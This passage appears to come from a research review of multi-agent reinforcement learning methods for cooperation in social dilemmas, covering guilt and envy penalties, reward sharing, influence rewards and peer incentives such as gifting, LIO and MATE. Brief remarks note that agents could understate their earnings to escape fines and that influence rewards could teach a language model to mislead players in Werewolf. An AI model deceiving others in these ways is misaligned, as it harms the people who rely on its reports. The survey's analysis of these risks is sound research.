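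In Cleanup, a guilty agent is penalized for picking apples while others clean. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, which makes more apples grow for the others. An envious agent can fine a free rider, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving certain apples alone. Guilt does not reliably indicate which ones, because it depends on who happened to find apples recently. Fines work better there because an envious agent fines whoever is ahead, and that agent is often overharvesting at the time. The group eats many more apples as a result, but it loses much of the gain to fines.

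When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. This supports their view that guilt and envy help by penalizing defection immediately, when its real consequences would come much later. In their simple calculation for guilt, a defector earns d in the short run and a cooperator earns less, c. Guilt subtracts some multiple of the defector's lead over the group average, and this lead grows with the number of cooperators. If the multiple is 2, defecting is less rewarding than cooperating once more than half the group cooperates. So guilt can sustain cooperation only if several agents cooperate early on. Hughes and colleagues argue that this happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

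They also tested the same penalties in two-player games modelled on laboratory experiments in which one person decides how much to give another. Each agent was in its own room and could press a button that moved, added or removed apples. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents gave apples away even when this could only reduce their own supply. The envy penalty that preserves the apples in Harvest also produced spite, as envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining any themselves.

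### Training on the group's reward

A simpler change is to make agents prosocial by training each one on the whole group's reward. Intermediate versions give weight α to the co-player's reward and 1 − α to the agent's own. (This α is not the envy weight.) If cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises its partner's by b, it increases the agent's weighted reward when αb > (1 − α)c, or α > c/(b + c). The smallest α that removes the dilemma is therefore larger when b is small relative to c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1 it is 1/4, in line with the self-interest level of 0.75.

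Sharing more of the reward than necessary makes learning harder. If ten agents' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, their total has ten times the variance of one agent's reward. An agent therefore needs roughly ten times as many episodes to detect the effect of one of its habits on the total. An agent that is rewarded while idle may also learn to stay idle, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

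Partial sharing reduces this noise. In Commons Harvest, a weight of about 40% was enough for Willis and colleagues' seven agents. If all seven rewards vary equally and independently, the six co-players' rewards at that weight add about as much variance as the agent's own reward has, compared with six times as much under full sharing. But a smaller weight also makes an agent's effect on others harder to detect, so agents probably learn fastest at a weight between the minimum and full sharing.

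### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone prosocial agent cooperates whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner learns to exploit it. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) shows that in a Stag Hunt, prosociality can benefit the agent itself. If a player earns 4 when both hunt the stag, 0 when it hunts alone, 3 when only its partner hunts and 1 when neither does, a selfish player hunts if it believes its partner will hunt with a probability above 1/2. If the player gives weight α to its partner's payoff and 1 − α to its own, the threshold falls to (1 − 3α)/2. At α = 1/6 it is 1/4, and above α = 1/3 the player hunts whatever it expects its partner to do. The partner then earns 4 by hunting and 3 by not hunting, so it learns to hunt too.

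Peysakhovich and Lerer proved more generally that, in any Stag Hunt of this kind, making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. They also proved that if one player is prosocial enough, joint hunting is the only stable result. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's own payoff therefore has a reason to make it prosocial.

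One experiment paired policy gradient learners that each earned 2 points for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial, so that it weighed both players' payoffs equally, helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed joint hunting. The payoffs help explain why. If a player who hunts alone loses 2 points, a selfish agent should hunt only if it believes its partner will hunt with probability at least 3/4. For a prosocial agent, the threshold is 3/8. It stays above zero because, in this version, a forager gains nothing from the other player's failed hunt.

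In larger groups, the effect depended on how the agents were connected. When four agents played only with a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of hunting. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. Prosociality also failed in a "weak-link" game, in which each player gives up points for the effort it chooses and everyone receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. If the others all choose an effort of 2, a player who raises its own to 3 loses a point and benefits nobody, so caring about the others gives it no reason to do so.

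Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on four video games. In one, a plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it young, or 2 points to each player if they let it ripen. A single prosocial agent helped, because once it waited, its partner easily learned to wait. A prosocial agent helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt. The stag moved towards the nearest agent and usually gored that agent before its partner arrived, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away. Changing the reward changes which behaviour earns the most reward, but the agents still have to discover that behaviour by chance.

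### Social value orientation

In psychology, a person's social value orientation is their preferred division of rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues expressed it as an angle in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An agent's reward angle is θ = arctan(r̄ / r), where r is its own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° if it earns nothing while they earn something. Each agent has a target angle, and its utility is U = r − w × |target − θ|, where w sets how much the target matters.

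With the earlier rewards of 2, 6 and 1, the others average 3.5, so the first agent's angle is arctan(1.75), or about 60°. An agent with a target of 45° is about 15° off. The angle would be the same if the rewards were 20, 60 and 10. Unlike reward sharing, this preference sets a target for how rewards are divided, so the agent gains nothing from it when everyone's rewards grow in proportion.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. Each game had 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, and 80 mixed populations, in which the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the group's total reward, with equality in brackets, where 1 means that all agents earned the same.

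| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Uniform altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of the reward. Someone had to eat the apples, so a few altruists learned to collect them while most learned to do the cooperative work. The mixed populations with an average of 75° shared the reward more evenly and earned by far the most in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return, which a few high-scoring agents cannot raise, and found 27.8 in mixed populations against 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

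They conclude that diversity helps, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, which no uniform population had, so they differed from every uniform population in average target as well as variety. Only an average of 45° was tested with both kinds of population. At that average, the return in HarvestPatch was 764 for mixed populations and 666 for uniform ones, a difference well within the variation between populations, and in Cleanup both kinds earned almost nothing. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median return only in HarvestPatch, and mainly when the average target was high.

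There is better evidence that an agent's target affects its own behaviour. McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes with one mixed population per game. Agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Cleanup they removed more waste and tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to pick. Overall, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

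### Altruism and fairness together

Concern for others' rewards does not by itself lead agents to share the work. An agent trained on the average of two rewards values 0 and 8 exactly as much as 4 and 4, so it has no reason to object if one agent does all the cleaning and the other eats all the apples. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both concerns into one formula:

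u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls its concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted average, so an agent with α = 0.3 assigns a value of 5.6 to an outcome where it gets 0 and its partner gets 8, but only 4 to an outcome where they get 4 each. At ρ = 0.2, the value of the unequal outcome falls to 1.34, while the value of the equal one stays at 4. Wei and colleagues write that agents with ρ = 0 ignore inequality, but in their formula that is true at ρ = 1. They apply the formula to the returns that follow an action, whereas the guilt and envy penalties use rewards that agents have already received.

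In one experiment, pairs of agents trained in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, with ten runs per method. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine runs with the combined formula and in two with inequity aversion. With selfish agents, and with agents trained on the pair's average reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. Total reward per step was 0.31 with the combined formula, 0.18 with the average reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with selfish agents. With a reliable beam, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs under the combined formula.

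Varying one setting at a time showed that more weight on the partner's reward made the pair clean more, while more concern for equality made them divide the cleaning and the apples more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning. The Harvest results are much weaker evidence because each method had a single run. With five agents, even extreme concern for equality did not fully prevent depletion.

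### Agents with unequal rewards

Guilt, envy and target angles all treat a difference in reward as a sign that someone has defected. This fails if the agents have different opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three. Comparing their sentences makes the defector look like the victim, so the guilt penalty falls on the cooperator, and envy gives the defector a further reason to harm its partner.

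Demir and colleagues tested two rewards meant to encourage cooperation in Harvest, and each led to a new kind of failure. They trained ten deep Q-learners, five of which earned 1.5 for each apple and five 0.5. With guilt and envy penalties, the low earners fell behind, received large penalties and stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a target angle for equal rewards, the low earners learned to aim the beam at the high earners, because removing them for 25 steps narrows the gap in rewards.

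Their solution is to measure each agent's running total on its own scale, from the lowest to the highest it has reached so far in the episode. They also multiply the penalties by a larger factor for agents whose actions affect others more. With these changes, both kinds of agent zapped less and harvested for longer in Harvest. In Coins, a high earner and a low earner learned to collect only coins of their own colour. However, the new scale can hide the fact that some agents have been shut out. Running totals start at zero, so an agent scores 1 when it picks its first apple after a long time without any, the same score as an agent at the best moment of a good episode.

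All these methods also require agents to know what others earn. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe the running totals of all the others, so their agents need this information after training too. Demir and colleagues relax the requirement by having each agent learn the totals of only the agents it can see, which also pass on older estimates of the rest. They report that this worked as well as full access. But it relies on agents reporting their totals truthfully, and an agent could gain by understating its own in a group where envious agents fine whoever is ahead.

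### Tuned weights

In most of these experiments, the researchers tried out several weights and kept the ones that worked best, often in the same games for which they then reported results:

| Experiment | Weights | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | envy 5, guilt 0.05 | search over both |
| McKee and colleagues | w = 0.2 in HarvestPatch, 0.1 in Cleanup | search with uniform altruists |
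| Wei and colleagues | α = 0.3 in both games; ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup, 0.6 in Harvest | search in each game |
| Demir and colleagues | a factor for each type of agent | by hand, to suit the game |

The results therefore show what a preference can achieve at a good setting, which a designer facing a new game would first have to find. A bad setting can undo the benefit. When Wei and colleagues put very little weight on an agent's own reward in Cleanup, both equality and the even division of cleaning collapsed. Conclusions about a whole method can also differ between experiments. Inequity-averse agents did better than selfish ones in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest but worse in Wei and colleagues', though the latter result comes from one run with two agents. McKee and colleagues' search is less of a problem for their own conclusion, because they tuned w for the uniform altruists that their mixed populations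 had to beat.

### Reward functions learned from rankings

Instead of choosing a formula and its weights, researchers can have a program learn the reward from judgements about whole episodes. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, do this in Harvest by repeating three steps:

1. The agents play, and a formula scores each episode as a whole, for example by the total number of apples they collected.
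2. A neural network assigns a reward to each action in each situation. The program adds up these rewards over two episodes and adjusts the network so that the episode with the better score gets the larger sum. If the sums are s₁ and s₂, the network's predicted probability that the first episode is better is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). With sums of 2 and 1, it is 73%.
3. Each agent learns from the rewards that the network assigns to its own observations and actions.

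Agents that learned from their own apples with PPO exhausted the resource and never recovered, while agents that learned from the network's rewards did recover. When the program compared the combined records of all agents, the network learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no others nearby, a rule nobody had programmed. When the program compared the records of single agents, the network showed no such pattern, yet the group collected about as many apples. Equality fell in this second version, but it stayed high after Caftory and colleagues changed the score to efficiency times equality.

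The experiment compared the learned-reward method only with agents rewarded for the apples they collected themselves. Since it scored episodes by the group's result, the fairer comparison would be with agents trained directly on the group's reward. Without that comparison, the experiment does not show that a learned reward works better than simply sharing rewards.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues learned a reward from 500 episodes of random play by two agents on a small grid. They ranked the episodes by how resilient the group was to the sudden loss of some apples, judging by consumption, remaining apples, equality and the time between meals. They then added the learned reward to each agent's reward for eating. In tests with new kinds of disruption, the agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, much less often than selfish agents did, and ate more apples overall. Their resilience scores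 were not significantly higher than those of agents trained with QMIX, an established method for training teams of agents.

The researchers still had to make many choices when the reward was learned. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried 27 versions and picked the best by several measures, including how rarely the agents ate the last apple. Some versions with high resilience scores produced agents that preserved the apples by hardly eating. The version they chose used six features they had designed, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple. Versions that learned from the raw state of the grid did worse, perhaps because 500 episodes were too few.

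### Where the preferences come from

In all these experiments, the researchers supply the concern for others, either as a formula or as the score used to rank episodes. Hughes and colleagues object that training on the group's reward assumes away the question of how altruism arises in individuals. The same objection applies to guilt and envy, although they can point to evidence that many people have such preferences. They leave open whether these preferences could evolve among learning agents. The experiments can show that a preference is enough to produce cooperation in a given game, but not that selfish agents would acquire it.

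Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem partly answers the objection, because in a Stag Hunt a selfish designer would choose a prosocial agent. This reasoning fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish partner exploits such an agent, so whether competing owners would install these preferences depends partly on the game. The argument also requires a partner that can learn. If the partner never starts hunting stag, the prosocial agent keeps losing reward on failed hunts, and its owner would have done better with a selfish one.

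## Experiments that reward influence over other agents

Agents motivated by guilt, envy or shared rewards need to know what their co-players earn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed an intrinsic reward that depends only on what the co-players do. An agent earns it when its action changes how a co-player is likely to act. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups with this reward collected more apples than groups of selfish agents.

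### Measuring influence

To find its influence on a co-player, an agent compares what the co-player is likely to do now with what it would have done on average:

1. The agent acts, and notes the probability of each action the co-player might take in response.
2. It works out what those probabilities would have been if it had acted differently in the same situation. Jaques and colleagues call these alternatives counterfactual actions.
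3. It averages the co-player's probabilities over all its own possible actions, weighting each by how likely it was to choose it.
4. It receives a reward equal to the difference between the first set of probabilities and the average.

For agent k, the reward is the sum over all co-players j of

D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

where aₖ and aⱼ are the two agents' actions, sⱼ is what j observes, and p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the average from step 3. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It multiplies each probability in the first distribution by the logarithm of its ratio to the matching probability in the second, and adds up the results. The agent's total reward is α times its reward from the game plus β times its influence.

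Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and a co-player copies it with probability 0.9 and goes the other way with probability 0.1. Averaged over the agent's two choices, the co-player goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. Whichever way the agent goes, its influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the co-player ignored the agent, the influence would be zero.

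The reward also depends on how predictable the agent is. If the agent goes left 90% of the time, the co-player's average action probabilities become 0.82 and 0.18. Going left then earns only 0.025 nats, because the co-player's response is close to its average, while going right earns 1.24. The agent averages about 0.15 nats per step, less than if it chose each direction equally often.

### Mutual information and empowerment

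This long-run average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that higher mutual information should improve coordination because it makes agents less uncertain about one another's policies. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but the influence reward goes to one agent for one action. Jaques and colleagues expected this to make it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions had an effect.

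The reward is related to empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) defines empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's sequence of actions and its later observations of the world, maximised over the ways it could choose those actions. A highly empowered agent could have a large effect on its future, whether or not it uses that ability. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, with the co-player's actions in place of the future state of the world.

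Influence and empowerment can still differ. An agent that always goes left has no influence on the copying co-player by the formula above, because the co-player's actual and average responses are the same. But its empowerment over the co-player's next move is 0.37 nats, because it could start going right.

### Direct influence and an accidental signal

Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments with groups of five agents, each with its own actor-critic network and a memory of earlier steps. In the first, some agents received the influence reward and the others did not. At each step the influencers acted first, and the others saw their actions even when the influencers were out of view. This order matters because two agents that act simultaneously on the same information cannot respond to each other, so their actions are independent given that information. To calculate the reward, the influencers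 also had access to the other agents' policies during training.

One comparison group had ordinary selfish agents, and another had agents that could see the others' actions but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, and adding the reward helped more. The best setting had three influencers in Harvest and one in Cleanup. The best Cleanup setting also rewarded the influenced agents, so the gain there may not come entirely from the influencer's own reward.

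Recordings of high-scoring groups in Cleanup suggest one way the reward helped. The influencer moved only to go after an apple, while the other agents wandered around waiting for apples to grow. An agent that saw the influencer move could therefore infer that an apple was nearby, even if it could not see the apple itself. When the influencer did not head for the orchard, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet.

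The influencer had thus learned to signal through its movements, which Jaques and colleagues compare to the dance honeybees use to direct one another to food. It lost little reward by standing still when there was nothing to collect, and doing so made each movement informative. The researchers report similar behaviour in Harvest. But these examples come from successful runs, and the recordings do not show how much of the extra reward came from signalling.

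### Messages and models of co-players

In the second experiment, each agent chose one symbol from a small set at each step and sent it to the others, who received it at the next step. Agents learned how to move from the game's reward alone, but they learned which symbols to send from both that reward and a reward for influencing what the others did. In Cleanup, training worked best when agents learned which symbols to send from the influence reward alone.

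Selfish agents often fail to learn a useful language when messages are free and have no meaning at first. In the comparison group, where agents learned to send messages using the game's reward alone, messages had almost no connection with what listeners did next. Agents with the influence reward used symbols more consistently to indicate their own actions. They also coordinated with listeners, but mostly in brief moments. An agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of steps.

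Agents that were influenced by messages more often also tended to get higher rewards from the game. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages helped listeners. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because successful training could produce both more responsive agents and higher rewards.

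In the third experiment, agents did not need access to each other's policies. Each agent trained an additional network to predict its co-players' next actions from what it saw and what they had just done, and used it to estimate how they would have responded if it had acted differently. It received the influence reward only for co-players in view, because it could predict their actions more accurately. This also gives agents a reason to stay near others, which is not necessarily useful. Agents that trained the same prediction network without the influence reward did better than ordinary selfish agents but worse than agents with the reward.

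The table gives each group's final collective reward. The figures for inequity aversion come from Hughes and colleagues' earlier experiments.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Direct influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than selfish agents in both games, but none did better than inequity aversion in both. The learned model was the best method in Cleanup but the weakest of the three versions in Harvest, where direct influence did best. It is therefore hard to say that influence is generally a better reward than inequity aversion, although it needs less information.

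The results come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each. Jaques and colleagues also compared the five best settings for each method and still found an advantage for influence. In Harvest, they excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raised the group's reward. Influence agents still scored highest when they multiplied collective reward by a measure of equality. This check is useful because prosocial agents in the study often divided rewards very unevenly. In Cleanup, no prosocial group that scored more than 20 points gave every agent a positive return.

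### Influence that does not help

The formula does not require influence to benefit the co-player or the group. In Harvest, for example, an agent may earn the influence reward by pointing its beam at a rival and making the rival step aside. Shah and colleagues point out that the reward is the same whether the effect helps or harms either agent.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the earlier example, a partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after the agent cooperates and 0.1 after it defects. An agent that cooperates half the time receives an influence reward of 0.37 nats for either move. If it cooperates 90% of the time, it receives 1.24 nats for each defection and only 0.025 for each cooperative move. An agent trained only on the influence reward would therefore keep choosing both moves equally often. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, it would earn 2 points a round, compared with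 2.7 if it always cooperated.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding influence may not always lead to cooperation, and that the result may depend on the game and the weight given to influence. They tested the reward in a small game where one agent was trapped in a box and another could either let it out or keep eating apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. But opening the box was the obvious way to gain influence in this game, and the apples never ran out. A test in which the agent could also trap a free co-player would have been more informative, because trapping the co-player would also change what it did next.

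Jaques and colleagues argue that messages are safer because a listener learns to act only from the game's reward, so it will learn to ignore messages that do not help it. But a message can help the listener without helping the group. In Harvest, for example, a message that leads a selfish agent to the last apples can help it eat them sooner. A listener may also be unable to tell which messages to ignore. Jaques and colleagues note that because their agents met repeatedly, a speaker that lied would lose its influence, but that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

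Some games directly reward players for misleading others. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) includes a task from One Night Werewolf, a game in which players vote to identify a hidden enemy. A model playing the enemy's helper must steer votes towards an innocent player. Training for influence here would teach the model to make the other players' decisions worse.

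### Rewarding only useful influence

Later researchers have tried to distinguish useful influence from influence that doesn't help. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, showed the problem in a game where two agents share a reward for rescuing one of three targets together. Rescuing target A earns 11 points, B earns 7 and C earns 5, but the agents lose 30 if one goes for A and the other for B. Two methods that always increased the mutual information in agents' behaviour were more likely than PMIC to leave the agents coordinating on the poorer targets.

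PMIC separates episodes with high returns from those with low returns. It then increases the mutual information between the game state and the agents' joint actions in the high-return episodes and reduces it in the low-return ones. This encourages agents to coordinate in ways that have worked and to abandon patterns that have not.

*MAGIC* (2026) applies a similar test to individual actions. It uses a learned model to predict how much the future states of an agent's teammates would change if the agent acted differently, and scores the action by that amount. It adjusts this score according to whether the action gives the team an advantage, then adds it to the reward.

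These changes address the objection but have a drawback in social dilemmas. PMIC assumes that all agents receive the same reward, so there is no conflict over which episodes are good. In a social dilemma, someone has to choose whose reward defines a good episode. If it is the group's reward, agents or their trainer must know what everyone earns, a requirement the influence reward was meant to avoid.

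Shah and colleagues simulated agents that act to increase empowerment, meaning an agent's control over its own future. Egoistic agents increase their own empowerment, while altruistic agents increase that of a particular co-player. When two egoistic agents were joined by a tendon, the stronger dominated the weaker, but agents of similar strength cooperated. In a simulated flock of 125, egoistic agents formed two groups heading in opposite directions. The agents calculated their actions from equations describing how the system moves, without reinforcement learning, and neither setting was a social dilemma. Giving a co-player more options could also make it easier for that co-player to defect.

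### Attempts to repeat the gains

*Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020) supports the general idea with a separate experiment, which added mutual information between agents' actions to their training objective in a commons game. The agents did better than a baseline without this term on every measure used. One limitation is that information about other agents is difficult to separate from information about the environment. For example, two agents that run towards the same apple behave alike even if neither affects the other.

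*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment in Cleanup and Harvest. It found no conclusive evidence that these intrinsic rewards changed the outcome when agents learned with PPO, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. The thesis used a different learning algorithm from Jaques and colleagues and did not tune its settings, so it does not clearly refute their results. In their experiment with learned models, the best influence weight in Harvest was about four times the best weight in Cleanup, so an untuned weight could easily hide a gain.

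Vinitsky and Jaques began an open-source version of the two games so that others could reproduce the work, but it does not settle the question either. A copy of its documentation, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, shows results only for untuned PPO and describes A3C, the actor-critic algorithm used in the original experiments, as untested.

This dependence on tuning weakens one of the original arguments for the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues presented the reward as an alternative to those that researchers design for a particular environment. Caftory and colleagues count it among those hand-designed rewards, and argue that such rewards build in strong assumptions about which behaviour is desirable. The formula is the same in every game, but researchers still have to find a weight that makes influence useful, judging this by the group's reward.

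## Experiments in which agents reward or punish one another

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what an agent would value besides the game's own reward. In another approach, called peer incentivization, agents can raise or lower one another's rewards during play, much as people do with wages, tips and fines. Rewarding or punishing a co-player usually reduces an agent's own reward, so a selfish agent still needs a reason to do so.

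### Gifts

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten deep Q-learners in Harvest and gave them a second beam with the same range as the tagging beam. Firing it splits a gift of 1 point equally among the agents it reaches. They compared three rules for who pays:

- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1 point.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent starts an episode with 40 points that it can give away but not keep.
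- **Replenishable budget:** each agent starts with nothing and gains 1 point to give away for every two apples it picks.

Groups with either kind of budget depleted the apples between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as did groups that could not give. Under the zero-sum rule, agents' returns barely dipped and reached their final level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the other groups.

Generosity probably explains little of this. Early in training, agents sometimes gave gifts by accident while exploring, and lost a point if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to avoid this loss by tagging whoever stood in front of them, which gave them early practice with the tagging beam. While the other groups were depleting the apples, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifting, yet kept more rivals out of play. When Lupu and Precup switched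 off both beams and tested the saved agents again, every group eventually overharvested, but the zero-sum groups took longer. This delay is the best evidence that gifts encouraged some restraint.

By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving under all three rules. One reason is that when a gift leads one agent to spare some apples, agents that gave nothing gain as much as the giver. The agents also could not tell one another apart, so they could not give only to those that gave in return.

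*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason why agents may not learn to reward one another. The giver loses some of its own reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after learning from what it received, usually over several episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode, so the giver learns from the loss but not from the later benefit.

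Gifts seem more useful when cooperation is already an equilibrium and agents only need to take the risk of cooperating. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied coordination games such as a Stag Hunt with a severe penalty for hunting alone. Without gifts, selfish agents often learned to forage, but agents that could give gifts did so early in training and learned to hunt together. Wang and colleagues also proved that zero-sum gifting adds no new equilibria in which nobody randomises, so it cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

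### Learning what to pay

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a separate neural network that decides how much to reward each co-player for its actions. Each agent trains this network by calculating how its incentives change what its co-players learn, and how that change affects its own return. Training repeats two updates:

1. The agents play an episode, and each recipient j updates its policy parameters θⱼ by policy gradient: θ′ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) Gₜ. Here β is the learning rate, aₜ and oₜ are the recipient's action and observation at step t, and Gₜ is its return from that step on, including the incentives it received.
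2. The agents play another episode with their new policies, and each giver i updates the parameters ηᵢ of its incentive network: ηᵢ ← ηᵢ + κ [ Σⱼ (∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ (∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ) − α ∂Lᵢ/∂ηᵢ ]. Here κ is a step size, Jᵢ is the giver's expected return from the game, Lᵢ is the discounted total of the incentives it gave in the first episode, and α sets how much that cost matters.

In the second update, the first factor in the sum measures how the incentives changed the recipient's policy. The second factor measures how a change in that policy affects the giver's return.

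Yang and colleagues use an escape room game to illustrate how one agent can learn to reward another. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever or for walking to a closed door. Suppose agent 1 always heads for the door and agent 2 pulls the lever with probability p. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of η for pulling, agent 2 gains η − 1 by pulling instead of staying put. In a simplified update with a learning rate of 0.1, p changes by 0.1 × (η − 1), so it falls if η is below 1 and rises if η is above 1. Agent 1's return is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, so each extra point of η adds 1.1 points to its return after agent 2's next update. Agent 1 therefore learns to raise η, even though it gains nothing from doing so in the current episode.

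The best possible total reward is 9 for two agents, and 8 for three agents when two must pull the lever. LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Selfish policy gradient agents stayed where they were or rushed to the closed door, so their total reward was negative. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied greatly between runs.

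In Cleanup, two LIO agents on small maps divided the work: one cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. They earned much more than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and nearly as much as agents that Yang and colleagues trained centrally on their joint reward. In one case, though, a cleaner temporarily stopped cleaning after receiving rewards for the wrong actions. Late in training, the harvester also rewarded shots that missed the waste, perhaps because its partner had stopped missing and the network had lost the distinction between hits and misses.

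An incentive in LIO raises the recipient's reward without taking any apples from the harvester who gives it. The penalty for giving incentives is used only to train the giver's incentive network, not its policy. LIO therefore solves an easier problem than zero-sum gifting, where every point one agent receives comes from another.

### Tokens of a fixed size

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned incentive with a fixed exchange called mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE). An agent whose situation has improved sends its neighbours a token worth x points. A neighbour that is also doing well once the token is counted replies with a token worth x, and one that is doing badly replies with a token worth −x.

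In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators each send a token and receive a positive reply, so each earns R + 2x. If only one player defects, the defector sends a token and gets a negative reply, so the defector earns T − x and the cooperator earns S + x. Two defectors exchange nothing. If the other player defects, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when x ≥ P − S. If the other player cooperates, the condition is x ≥ (T − R)/3. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, both conditions hold when x is at least 1.

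Phan and colleagues report that their method, which uses only local information, produced significantly more cooperation than earlier peer incentive methods in three social dilemmas. But someone has to choose the token's value, x. If all four payoffs become ten times larger and x is still 1, cooperating with a defector earns 1 while defecting earns 10, so the tokens no longer support cooperation.

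Two later methods try to avoid a preset token. *MEDIATE* (2024) calculates token values from each agent's own estimates of future reward. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), agents share how much their situation has improved and penalize themselves for inequality. They learned faster than agents using MATE in a four-agent environment.

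### Incentives under changing rewards

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, built the incentive from the agents' own rewards, so that it grows and shrinks with them. They call the method DRIVE. It works as follows:

1. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current stage of training, minus the number it received.
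3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own.

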